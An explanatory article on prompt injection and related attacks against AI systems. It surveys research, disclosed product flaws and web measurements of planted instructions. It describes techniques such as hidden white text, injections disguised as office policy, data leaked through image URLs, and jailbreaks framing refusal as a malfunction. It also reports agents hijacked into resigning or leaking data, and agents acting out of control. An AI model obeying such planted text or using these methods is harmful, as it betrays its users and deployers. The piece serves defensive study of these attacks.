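# Whether criminals and states have begun attacking AI systems themselves: prompt injection and related attacks in practice

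## What counts as an attack on an AI system

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a model, or the software around it, work against the people who run it or rely on it. Computer scientists have studied such attacks for years as adversarial machine learning. They became more pressing when companies began to build products on large language models and connect them to mailboxes, browsers and company databases. Someone who can get the right text into such a product may be able to steer it. Researchers have done this in tests, but it is much less clear whether criminals and states also do it, for money or for intelligence.

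Most news about AI and hacking is about attackers using AI, which can happen without anyone attacking an AI system. In May 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted a criminal group, and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the group had tried to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which hostile groups tried to use the company's model Claude. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence arm, went further in a comment published in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, saying that one can now assume every threat actor uses AI in some capacity.

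### Tool and target

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the document behind the May announcement, has parts headed "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". In the tool part, attackers use a model against something else, asking it to find software flaws, write malware or research a victim's staff. In the target part, they attack the AI system itself. The tool part is much larger and includes five of the six developments listed in the document's summary. The sixth is tampering with the software components that AI products depend on.

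The analysts also judged that the most advanced models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", and that attackers were getting in through the surrounding software. That judgement needs some care because Google sells one of the models and the claim is about breaking a model's core security logic. A model can still follow instructions in a stranger's email when that logic is intact, so the finding largely leaves open how well models resist planted instructions.

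"Threat actor" is the security industry's term for a person or group that acts with hostile intent, such as a criminal gang, a state service or a contractor working for one. The term excludes researchers, pranksters and testers, but they can use the same techniques, so the technique alone is not enough to identify a threat actor. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to try to get local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop. People may well object to this, but a cloud provider policing its own service is a poor example of a criminal attacking AI.

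### How a working model can be attacked

A company might connect an AI assistant to its employees' mailboxes. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that describe the assistant's job. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, for example, the software fetches the emails. It may also add passages from a company database (retrieval-augmented generation) and output from tools such as a calendar. The software combines the system prompt, the request and all this material into one long text for the model. The developer has authority over the assistant, and so, within limits, does the employee. The sender of an email has none, but the model has no built-in barrier that prevents it from following commands in the email.

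In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be properly fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a programmer can pass the user's entry to the database as a parameter, which the database engine will never treat as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers can reduce the risk by labelling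 untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight, but neither measure guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in those passages. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the weakness completely.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a program with many into using them on the attacker's behalf. The possible damage depends on what the model can do. If the mailbox assistant can only write summaries, a hostile email can at worst produce a false summary. Many newer products are agents, in which the model can act through tools. The model issues a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then chooses its next step. Hostile text that enters this loop can redirect later steps. David C's rule is to assume the worst an attacker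 could do with direct access to the same tools.

Security catalogues have begun to list attacks on AI agents. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' techniques, added an entry this year called "AI-Enabled Exfiltration", according to Lupa.cz's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*. The entry describes an attacker who plants an instruction in content that an agent processes, so that the agent uses its own connections to company systems to send data out.

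### The main kinds of attack

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The name dates from 2022. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. Lupa.cz describes a harmless demonstration that the Spanish hacker Chema Alonso gave in Prague. A comics shop's chatbot refused when he openly asked for programming help, but when he put the request inside a question about which comic to buy, it wrote him a program that draws a cat. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants the text where the model will later read it. With the mailbox assistant, a stranger could send an email containing a line that asks the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and the employee who asked for a summary might never see that line.

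A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do something its safety rules forbid, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. It overlaps with direct prompt injection, and the terms are used loosely. Google's security researchers, introducing a search of the web for planted instructions, describe direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot, and the company's threat analysts call one sort of jailbreak a simple form of prompt injection. The useful difference is that a jailbreak gets round restrictions meant to prevent harm to others, whereas Alonso got round a shopkeeper's wish to keep the conversation on comics. A headline count of "prompt injections" that does not separate direct from indirect may therefore consist mostly of users trying to get chatbots to break their rules.

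Other attacks work without written instructions. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. In a well-known case, small changes to a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. *Data poisoning* means planting material in a model's training data, for example by publishing the same false claim on hundreds of pages in the hope that a developer will collect them. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to training, but it is sometimes also used for planting false claims on pages that a chatbot looks up while composing an answer. This wider use resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the pages supply false facts rather than commands.

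*Model extraction* targets the model as intellectual property. An attacker sends it queries and uses the answers to work out how it is built or to make something that performs about as well. Researchers have shown that queries cannot yield an exact copy. AI companies mostly worry about a version called distillation, in which an attacker, such as a rival firm, trains its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions. A *supply-chain attack* compromises a package, plug-in or service that the victim's system depends on. For example, a gang might slip password-stealing code into a free library that thousands of AI products load.

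### Two senses of "customised"

An attack "customised" for AI can be so in a broad or a narrow sense. In the broad sense, the attack works only because the target is a model. For example, a hidden instruction to ignore the user has no effect on an ordinary web browser. In the narrow sense, the attacker has tailored the attack to a particular model or product.

One criminal group's attacks include examples of both. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's findings on UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, a group that steals credentials by tampering with open-source software. The group put text into the comments of its malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the analysis. This was customised in the broad sense, because comments have no effect when a program runs and the text could only matter to a model that reads them. The group's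 malware also hid files in the project folders that coding assistants use, and planted configuration files to push the assistants into running its scripts. This was customised in the narrow sense, because it required knowing how particular products arrange their folders.

An attack can also meet the narrow definition without meeting the broad one. If a planted startup command runs as soon as a developer opens a project, the attacker has tailored it to a product, but no model has read it. The distinction bears on how much effort attackers are making. Anyone can write a general-purpose sentence addressed to AI readers in a minute and paste it everywhere. Tailoring takes study and usually testing, so a criminal who does it presumably expects the product's users to be worth robbing.

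### Five levels of evidence

Reports of attacks on AI range from laboratory exercises to thefts, often under similar headlines. A scale of five levels keeps them apart:

1. Researchers demonstrate an attack.
2. Someone finds a hostile attempt, such as an instruction hidden on a live web page.
3. Evidence shows that an attempt reached a deployed AI system.
4. An attack succeeds, with harm to a victim or gain to the attacker.
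5. One actor succeeds repeatedly.

Even specialists can mistake a research demonstration for an active threat. The security firm ESET did so with PromptLock, a piece of ransomware that calls a language model. It was a proof of concept by university researchers, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains. PromptLock uses an AI system rather than attacking one, but the same mistake is easy to make with a hidden instruction on a website, because the page may be a researcher's test.

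The larger and more common error is to jump from level 2 to level 4. Google's search of the public web found text instructing AI systems to delete all the files on a user's machine, but the researchers thought such attacks unlikely to succeed, SecurityWeek reported. For that payload (the hostile instructions or code that an attack delivers) to delete any files, an AI system must first visit the page. The hidden text must survive any cleaning the software does before it passes the page to the model. The model must then act on the text, which depends on the model and on the wording. The system also needs a tool that can delete files, permission to use it on the right machine, and no step at which it asks the user to confirm. If the payload is meant to steal data, the data must also get back to the attacker. Someone who finds the page can tell that its author attempted an attack, but not whether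 any of these conditions were met.

Two court cases show the difference between levels 2 and 3. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes how lawyers in Brazil added an instruction to a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction, which puts the case at level 3, because the text reached a working system and failed. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to side with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, so as far as anyone has shown, the case stays at level 2, although software on the other side might have read the text. He still lost his electronic filing privileges.

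### Borderline cases

It is not always clear whether an incident involving both AI and crime counts as an attack on an AI system. The answer usually depends on what the attacker was after and whether the method relied on how a model handles text.

Malware that calls a model counts as using AI as a tool, not as attacking it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTSPY, a program that gives its operators hidden control of an Android phone, sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model. The model returns an action and a position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe. The prompt does include a small jailbreak, since it gives the model a harmless-sounding role to get past its safety filters. But the victim is the phone's owner, and the attacker uses the model throughout to control the phone.

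Jailbreaks that hackers use to get help from a model are harder to classify. In a campaign that researchers named Operation Snowball, an unknown Chinese-speaking operator gave a version of the DeepSeek Flash model a 78,000-character jailbreak prompt describing refusal as a malfunction. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that the agent refused nothing in more than 70 sessions, and that it broke into a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms. Google's analysts place jailbreaks of this sort under "AI as a Tool", while Vassilev and colleagues count them as attacks on the AI system, in a separate category called "misuse enablement". Both classifications are defensible, because the operator attacked the model's safety rules to use it against somebody else. Such a case is good evidence that criminals work to defeat those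 rules, but not that they have turned an AI system against the people who depend on it.

Using someone else's AI model at their expense is known in the trade as LLMjacking. An attacker can do it with a stolen API key, the password-like string that lets software use a paid model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans for reachable models, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. One operator sent it the full working instructions of a hacking agent, with about 74 tools and a limit of 100,000 steps, evidently expecting a real model to run the attack while its owner paid the bill. In such cases the account is the target of ordinary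 theft, and the model is a tool. The theft doesn't depend on how a model processes text, although this operator also included a jailbreak to keep the model from refusing. Because the service was a decoy, the recorded requests show an attempt but no actual victim.

An AI gateway is a program that passes a company's requests to several model providers, so it holds the access keys for all of them. If an intruder exploits a conventional software flaw in a gateway, such as a login check that can be skipped, the target is an AI system. Google's analysts classify the compromise of LiteLLM, a popular gateway that criminals reached through tampered software, as this kind of attack. But the same flaw would let an intruder into a payroll server, so the attack is not customised in the broad sense. Nor was the attack on the healthcare organisation in Mitchell's account, from which extortionists stole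 a proprietary AI model along with drug research. If conventional break-ins like these count, then criminals do attack AI systems. It is harder to establish whether they use methods that exploit the models themselves.

David C uses the example of the job applicant to explain indirect prompt injection. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him. The technique makes this an attack on an AI system, customised in the broad sense, and it reaches level 4 if it gets him the interview. The applicant is not an organised criminal, and neither are the litigants in Brazil and Connecticut. Their attempts show that the method is easy enough for people with no hacking skill to try, but provide little evidence about organised crime or intelligence services. Anyone counting hidden instructions on the web or in documents therefore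 has to separate out such cases.

AI agents that break into computer systems on their own are a separate category, because nobody has attacked the agent. Știrile ProTV cites a monitoring site that attributes dozens of unintended cyberattacks this year to AI systems that slipped out of control. Anna Pham, who discovered Operation Snowball, said it was not one of these, because the agent did what its operator had set it to do. To the victim, a runaway agent may look much like one that a stranger has hijacked with planted text, and investigators can tell them apart only by finding out what the agent had read.

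## What researchers have shown in tests and against live products

An agent chooses each step on the basis of everything it has read so far. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set this out formally. Before step t, the agent works from a context

H_t = (s, u, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_1, …, o_{t−1}),

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's request, each a is an action the agent has taken, and each o is the material that came back from a tool. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection cannot change s, u or the agent's past actions. But anyone who can send the user an email can write part of an o, and that text then stays in the context for every later step. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, whether or not it also finishes the user's.

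Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. Google researchers credit Kai Greshake with the term in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. The 2023 examples are dated because the products have changed many times since, but the weakness behind them remains.

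### Why a complete fix is hard

The history of SQL injection suggests what a complete fix for prompt injection would require. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. They are rare on websites today because of better defaults and methods such as parameterized queries, which keep data separate from instructions. Some processors enforce a similar separation in hardware by tagging memory according to its purpose. In both cases, a mechanism outside the attacker's reach enforces the separation. A language model has no obvious place for such a mechanism, since even a developer's labels reach the model as more text.

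Filters that look for known phrases don't help much either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The agent also can't refuse the task the way a chatbot can refuse a request for malware. He and colleagues point out that the user's request in an injection attack is legitimate, and that the hostile text sits among data the agent needs. If the agent stopped whenever it saw something suspicious, anyone could halt it by sending an email.

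Hostile text may also look like ordinary office business. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one injection that got past a detector in tests. It was written as a note about a company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. An employee might know that no such policy existed, but a detector given only the note has little information to judge it by.

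In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), which concerns its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. This is a notable admission about a product the company wants people to trust, but it is also convenient, since customers may be more forgiving of a flaw that nobody can fix. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before settling on an injection, the attacking model could test it in a simulator and see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one resulting attack, an email told the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. This was a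 demonstration, and OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

The most dependable defence is to limit what the agent can do. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges while processing someone's material than that person has, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the mailbox assistant could not forward invoices while reading a stranger's email, however persuasive the email was.

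CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses one model to plan the work from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no tools, to read the untrusted material. When He and colleagues tried CaMeL on a small open model, pre-written attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, against 33.3% with no defence. But the agent finished the user's task in 37% of the attacked runs, compared with 44% for the unprotected agent. People buy agents to act on their email and documents, so vendors have a commercial reason not to restrict them heavily.

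### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Google's own test illustrates how researchers measure the problem. An agent that can read and send email receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned, say, a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the passport number to the attacker, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. The researchers repeat this with many conversations whose contents the attacker does not know, so the same wording has to work on all of them. The *attack success rate* is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

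Test results depend heavily on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack uses text written in advance, while an adaptive attacker watches how the system responds, rewrites the text and tries again. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with a method they thought likely to beat it. They trained a model to write attacks, ran a genetic search in which a model keeps varying the more promising ones, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The reported attack success rate for most of the defences had been near zero. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

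Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public test bed with simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%.

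Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs issue the same command, MELON concludes that the command came from planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked. When they did know, they added an instruction telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the hostile part, and the success rate rose to 95%. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded in every one.

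These are deliberately worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who emails a stranger gets no such feedback. Two of the 12 defences are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, which are probably what most criminals would try first.

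By November 2026 defenders had made some progress. A study by He and colleagues began with the usual way of hardening an agent, which is to run an automated attacker, collect the attacks that work and retrain the agent on them. An attack tool called PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks against the small open model Qwen3-4B, while a rival tool, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39%. Yet training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. When the retraining used reinforcement learning, attackers could still hijack the PISmith-trained model in up to 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

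He and colleagues think this is partly because an attack tool that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, then rewords it thousands of times. Their system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check whether an action serves the user's request before taking it.

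Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models tested this way. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that they chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The test therefore concentrates on known weak spots. The table gives success rates for the stronger of two adaptive methods, a genetic search with up to 248 attempts per task.

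| Model | Before PIPETTE | With another trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10% |

The 92.5% is striking because GPT-OSS-20B was trained to put its developer's and user's instructions first. With PIPETTE, the search still broke four of the 40 tasks.

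Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time in one study and 12.5% in the other. Differences in the models and tasks probably explain part of this gap, but success rates also depend on the attacker, and the two studies used different ones. He and colleagues ran theirs on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they say an attacker with a bigger budget might succeed more often.

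### What companies report about their newest models

AI companies now publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

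Newer models have done much better. The security firm Gray Swan runs an injection benchmark that gives the attacker 15 attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result so far. A month later Opus 5 beat it, with attackers succeeding 2.0% of the time, against 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test of browser agents in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. That result depended on two layers of software around the model, one that scanned incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocked dangerous actions. Without them the attack success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

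Much of OpenAI's progress comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses internally. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, an earlier model. OpenAI then trained later models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of its direct injections. However, an outside criminal would usually have to attack indirectly, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and external content.

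OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The harm was trivial and the attacker was OpenAI's own, but the agent was handling real stock and orders.

Most of these numbers come from companies testing their own products. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own evaluations, and the results vary widely between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Nvidia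 model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. A company that does so without adding its own protections is much easier to attack than the best results suggest.

In widely reported tests, Cisco attacked 15 commercial models by having a tester play a user who rephrases a request after each refusal. Success rates over several turns ranged from about 8% to 88%. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* calls these attacks prompt injections, but most of the methods are closer to jailbreaks, so the results are little help in judging whether a stranger's email could take over a company's agent.

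### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance passes 50% on the 69th attempt.

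Real attempts are often not independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, with p at 17.8%, it predicts a success rate of 79% after eight attempts and near certainty long before the 200th, but in the actual test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones. For example, if an attack always works in a fifth of situations and never in the rest, the success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand. Whenever p varies between situations, putting the average p into the formula overstates the attacker's chances over repeated attempts.

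For the same reason, nobody can calculate Opus 5's rate after 100 attempts from its 2.0% after 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 13%. The true figure could be close to 2% if the remaining scenarios are secure, or well above 13% if the attacker learns from each failure.

Suppose a criminal sends the same hidden instruction to 100 companies that use the same assistant. If it works at one company, it may well work at most of them. If the assistant reliably ignores it, sending 100 copies is hardly better than sending one. More attempts can help if the attacker learns from each failure and writes a better version, but that requires seeing what happened, which is easy with a test account and hard in a stranger's mailbox. Repeated failures can also expose the attacker. David C advises developers to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine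 the attack before it works.

### Flaws in products on sale

Researchers have also attacked widely used products and then told the vendors. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee did not need to open. The email's instructions were worded as if for a person, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material. Following the planted instructions, Copilot would put some of that material into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send it to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the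 flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected.

ChatGPT had a comparable problem once users could connect it to their email and cloud storage. The security firm Radware found the flaw and called it ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes an attack that starts with an email containing white text on a white background or text in a font of size zero, or with a file that the user uploads. If ChatGPT read the text, it could send private data to an outside server. The text could also plant a command in ChatGPT's memory, giving the attacker lasting access, and use the victim's mailbox to spread to other people. Radware said that OpenAI had fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, without explaining how, and TechRadar's account mentions no real victims.

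Salt Labs, another group of security researchers, got further with Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code. At first Manus recognised the hidden instruction in their email and warned the user, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to follow the instruction before a safety check stopped it. They then disguised a harmless piece of code in an obscure form of JavaScript. Manus decoded the text, apparently to see what it contained, and this ran the code on its server before Manus warned the user. A hostile program sent the same way could have let an outsider run code inside the agent's working environment. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports, and the attack no longer works. The article describes no use of the flaw by criminals.

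In July 2026 four research teams published findings within about ten days. The findings are less alike than Constantin (2026) suggested in *AI agent security*, which treated them as four versions of one flaw. One involves planted text that arrives by email and ends up in an agent's memory, much as with ZombieAgent. Another involves a poisoned model, which is tampered with before the user gives the agent any work. A third is a survey of connectors, the add-ons that link agents to other services.

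The remaining finding, by Manifold Security, is a conventional software flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it never checked whether a person had really clicked. Another extension in the same browser could therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. By default, Claude still asks the user to approve the task, but with "Act without asking" switched on it goes ahead silently. The attack is tailored to this product but doesn't exploit the way models handle text.

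Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day. TechRadar reported that the vulnerable code remained unchanged through eight updates. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in the current version and said there was no patch as of 14 July. Attackers could have learned of the flaw from the news while it was still unpatched, but neither Manifold's research nor The Hacker News's confirmation is evidence that anyone exploited it.

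At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that summer, the firm Zenity showed that attackers could use ordinary content to take over five AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. Notebookcheck reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, with no click from the victim. Zenity had first demonstrated the method in March, on Perplexity's Comet browser. Anthropic's perfect score in the browser test a few weeks earlier does not rule out such attacks, because the test covered 129 scenarios with two extra defences switched on, and attackers can try other scenarios or target users with a different setup.

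### What a disclosed flaw leaves open

All of these cases are at level 1, including those that involved live products. Salt Labs ran code on Manus's server, but it was testing the product and the code did nothing harmful. A criminal would still have had to find the flaw before it was fixed, reach someone who used Manus with Gmail, and get something worthwhile out of the attack.

A software flaw can have a CVE number even if no attacker has ever used it. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier, so that vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same one. A researcher's report can be enough to add a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

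The vendor of a product like Copilot holds most of the records that could reveal an attack. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore useful evidence, although Microsoft has an interest in the answer and can speak only for what its records would show. The disclosures show that outsiders could have attacked widely used AI products, in some cases with only an email. To learn whether criminals or states did so, investigators have to look for hostile text where attackers would leave it, as Google did on the public web.

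## Hidden instructions found on public websites

The public web is the easiest place to look for hostile text, since anyone can download a page and read its code. Such text is also easy to plant there, because a site's owner can hide a line from human visitors, for example in a code comment. Between March and July 2026, five research teams published collections of such text from live sites. By themselves, these finds are at level 2.

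### Searching billions of pages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. The archive lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google first looked for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

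The later steps are necessary because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use. Even a real instruction to an AI system may be well meant. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to obey them.

An invented example shows how badly false alarms can swamp a search of this size. Suppose an archive holds 2.5 billion pages and one page in a million is hostile, which makes 2,500 hostile pages. A detector catches 90% of them, or 2,250. It raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of harmless pages, but there are so many harmless pages that this produces about 250,000 false alarms. The share of flagged pages that are really hostile is

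2,250 / (2,250 + 250,000) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of the flags are therefore wrong. For half of them to be right, the detector could misjudge only about one harmless page in 1.1 million. If a second check discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the hostile pages, about 2,025 hostile and 2,500 harmless pages remain, few enough for people to read.

Google did not publish the numbers for its own filtering, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published theirs for a comparable academic search in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to an AI system. These were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, across only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

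### What the text asks for

Google sorted most of what it found into six kinds. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include helpful context, to promote their business, or to leave the site alone. One owner tried to lure AI visitors to a page that streams text forever. The other two kinds were malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google found only a few attempts at theft, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

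Khodayari and colleagues added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table gives counts for the main purposes. The rows overlap because some instructions have more than one purpose.

| What the text asks an AI system to do | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Produce junk, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
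| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Give itself away as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Drop its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Reveal secrets or its system prompt | 13 | 10 |

The share of attacks in this collection depends heavily on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class the requests for junk as offensive, along with promotion, theft and destructive commands, and by that definition up to two-thirds of the instructions are attacks. If only theft and destructive commands count, the share is about 1%. The narrower figure is the better guide to crime because, in the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote 81% of the instructions, and most seem to be aimed at the crawlers that collect material for AI companies. An owner who tells a crawler to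 return random numbers is probably trying to spoil the data it collects, from which a criminal would gain little.

Many of these instructions might also never reach a model. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, and an agent that reads only the page itself would not receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues tested what happens when the text does reach a model, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing instructions from the collection. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when the software had reduced the page to plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software kept the page's structure, which can help the model tell that a line comes from a comment or a hidden block. These rates are for summarising, so they don't show how often an agent with a payment tool would make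 a payment.

Google also repeated its search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no count, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Even the larger increase might come from a few people, since one owner can put the same line on every page of a large site. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,463 pages with nearly the same request for a story, all on two hosts. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the archives. The figure is some evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how many people are involved.

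### Scams written for AI readers

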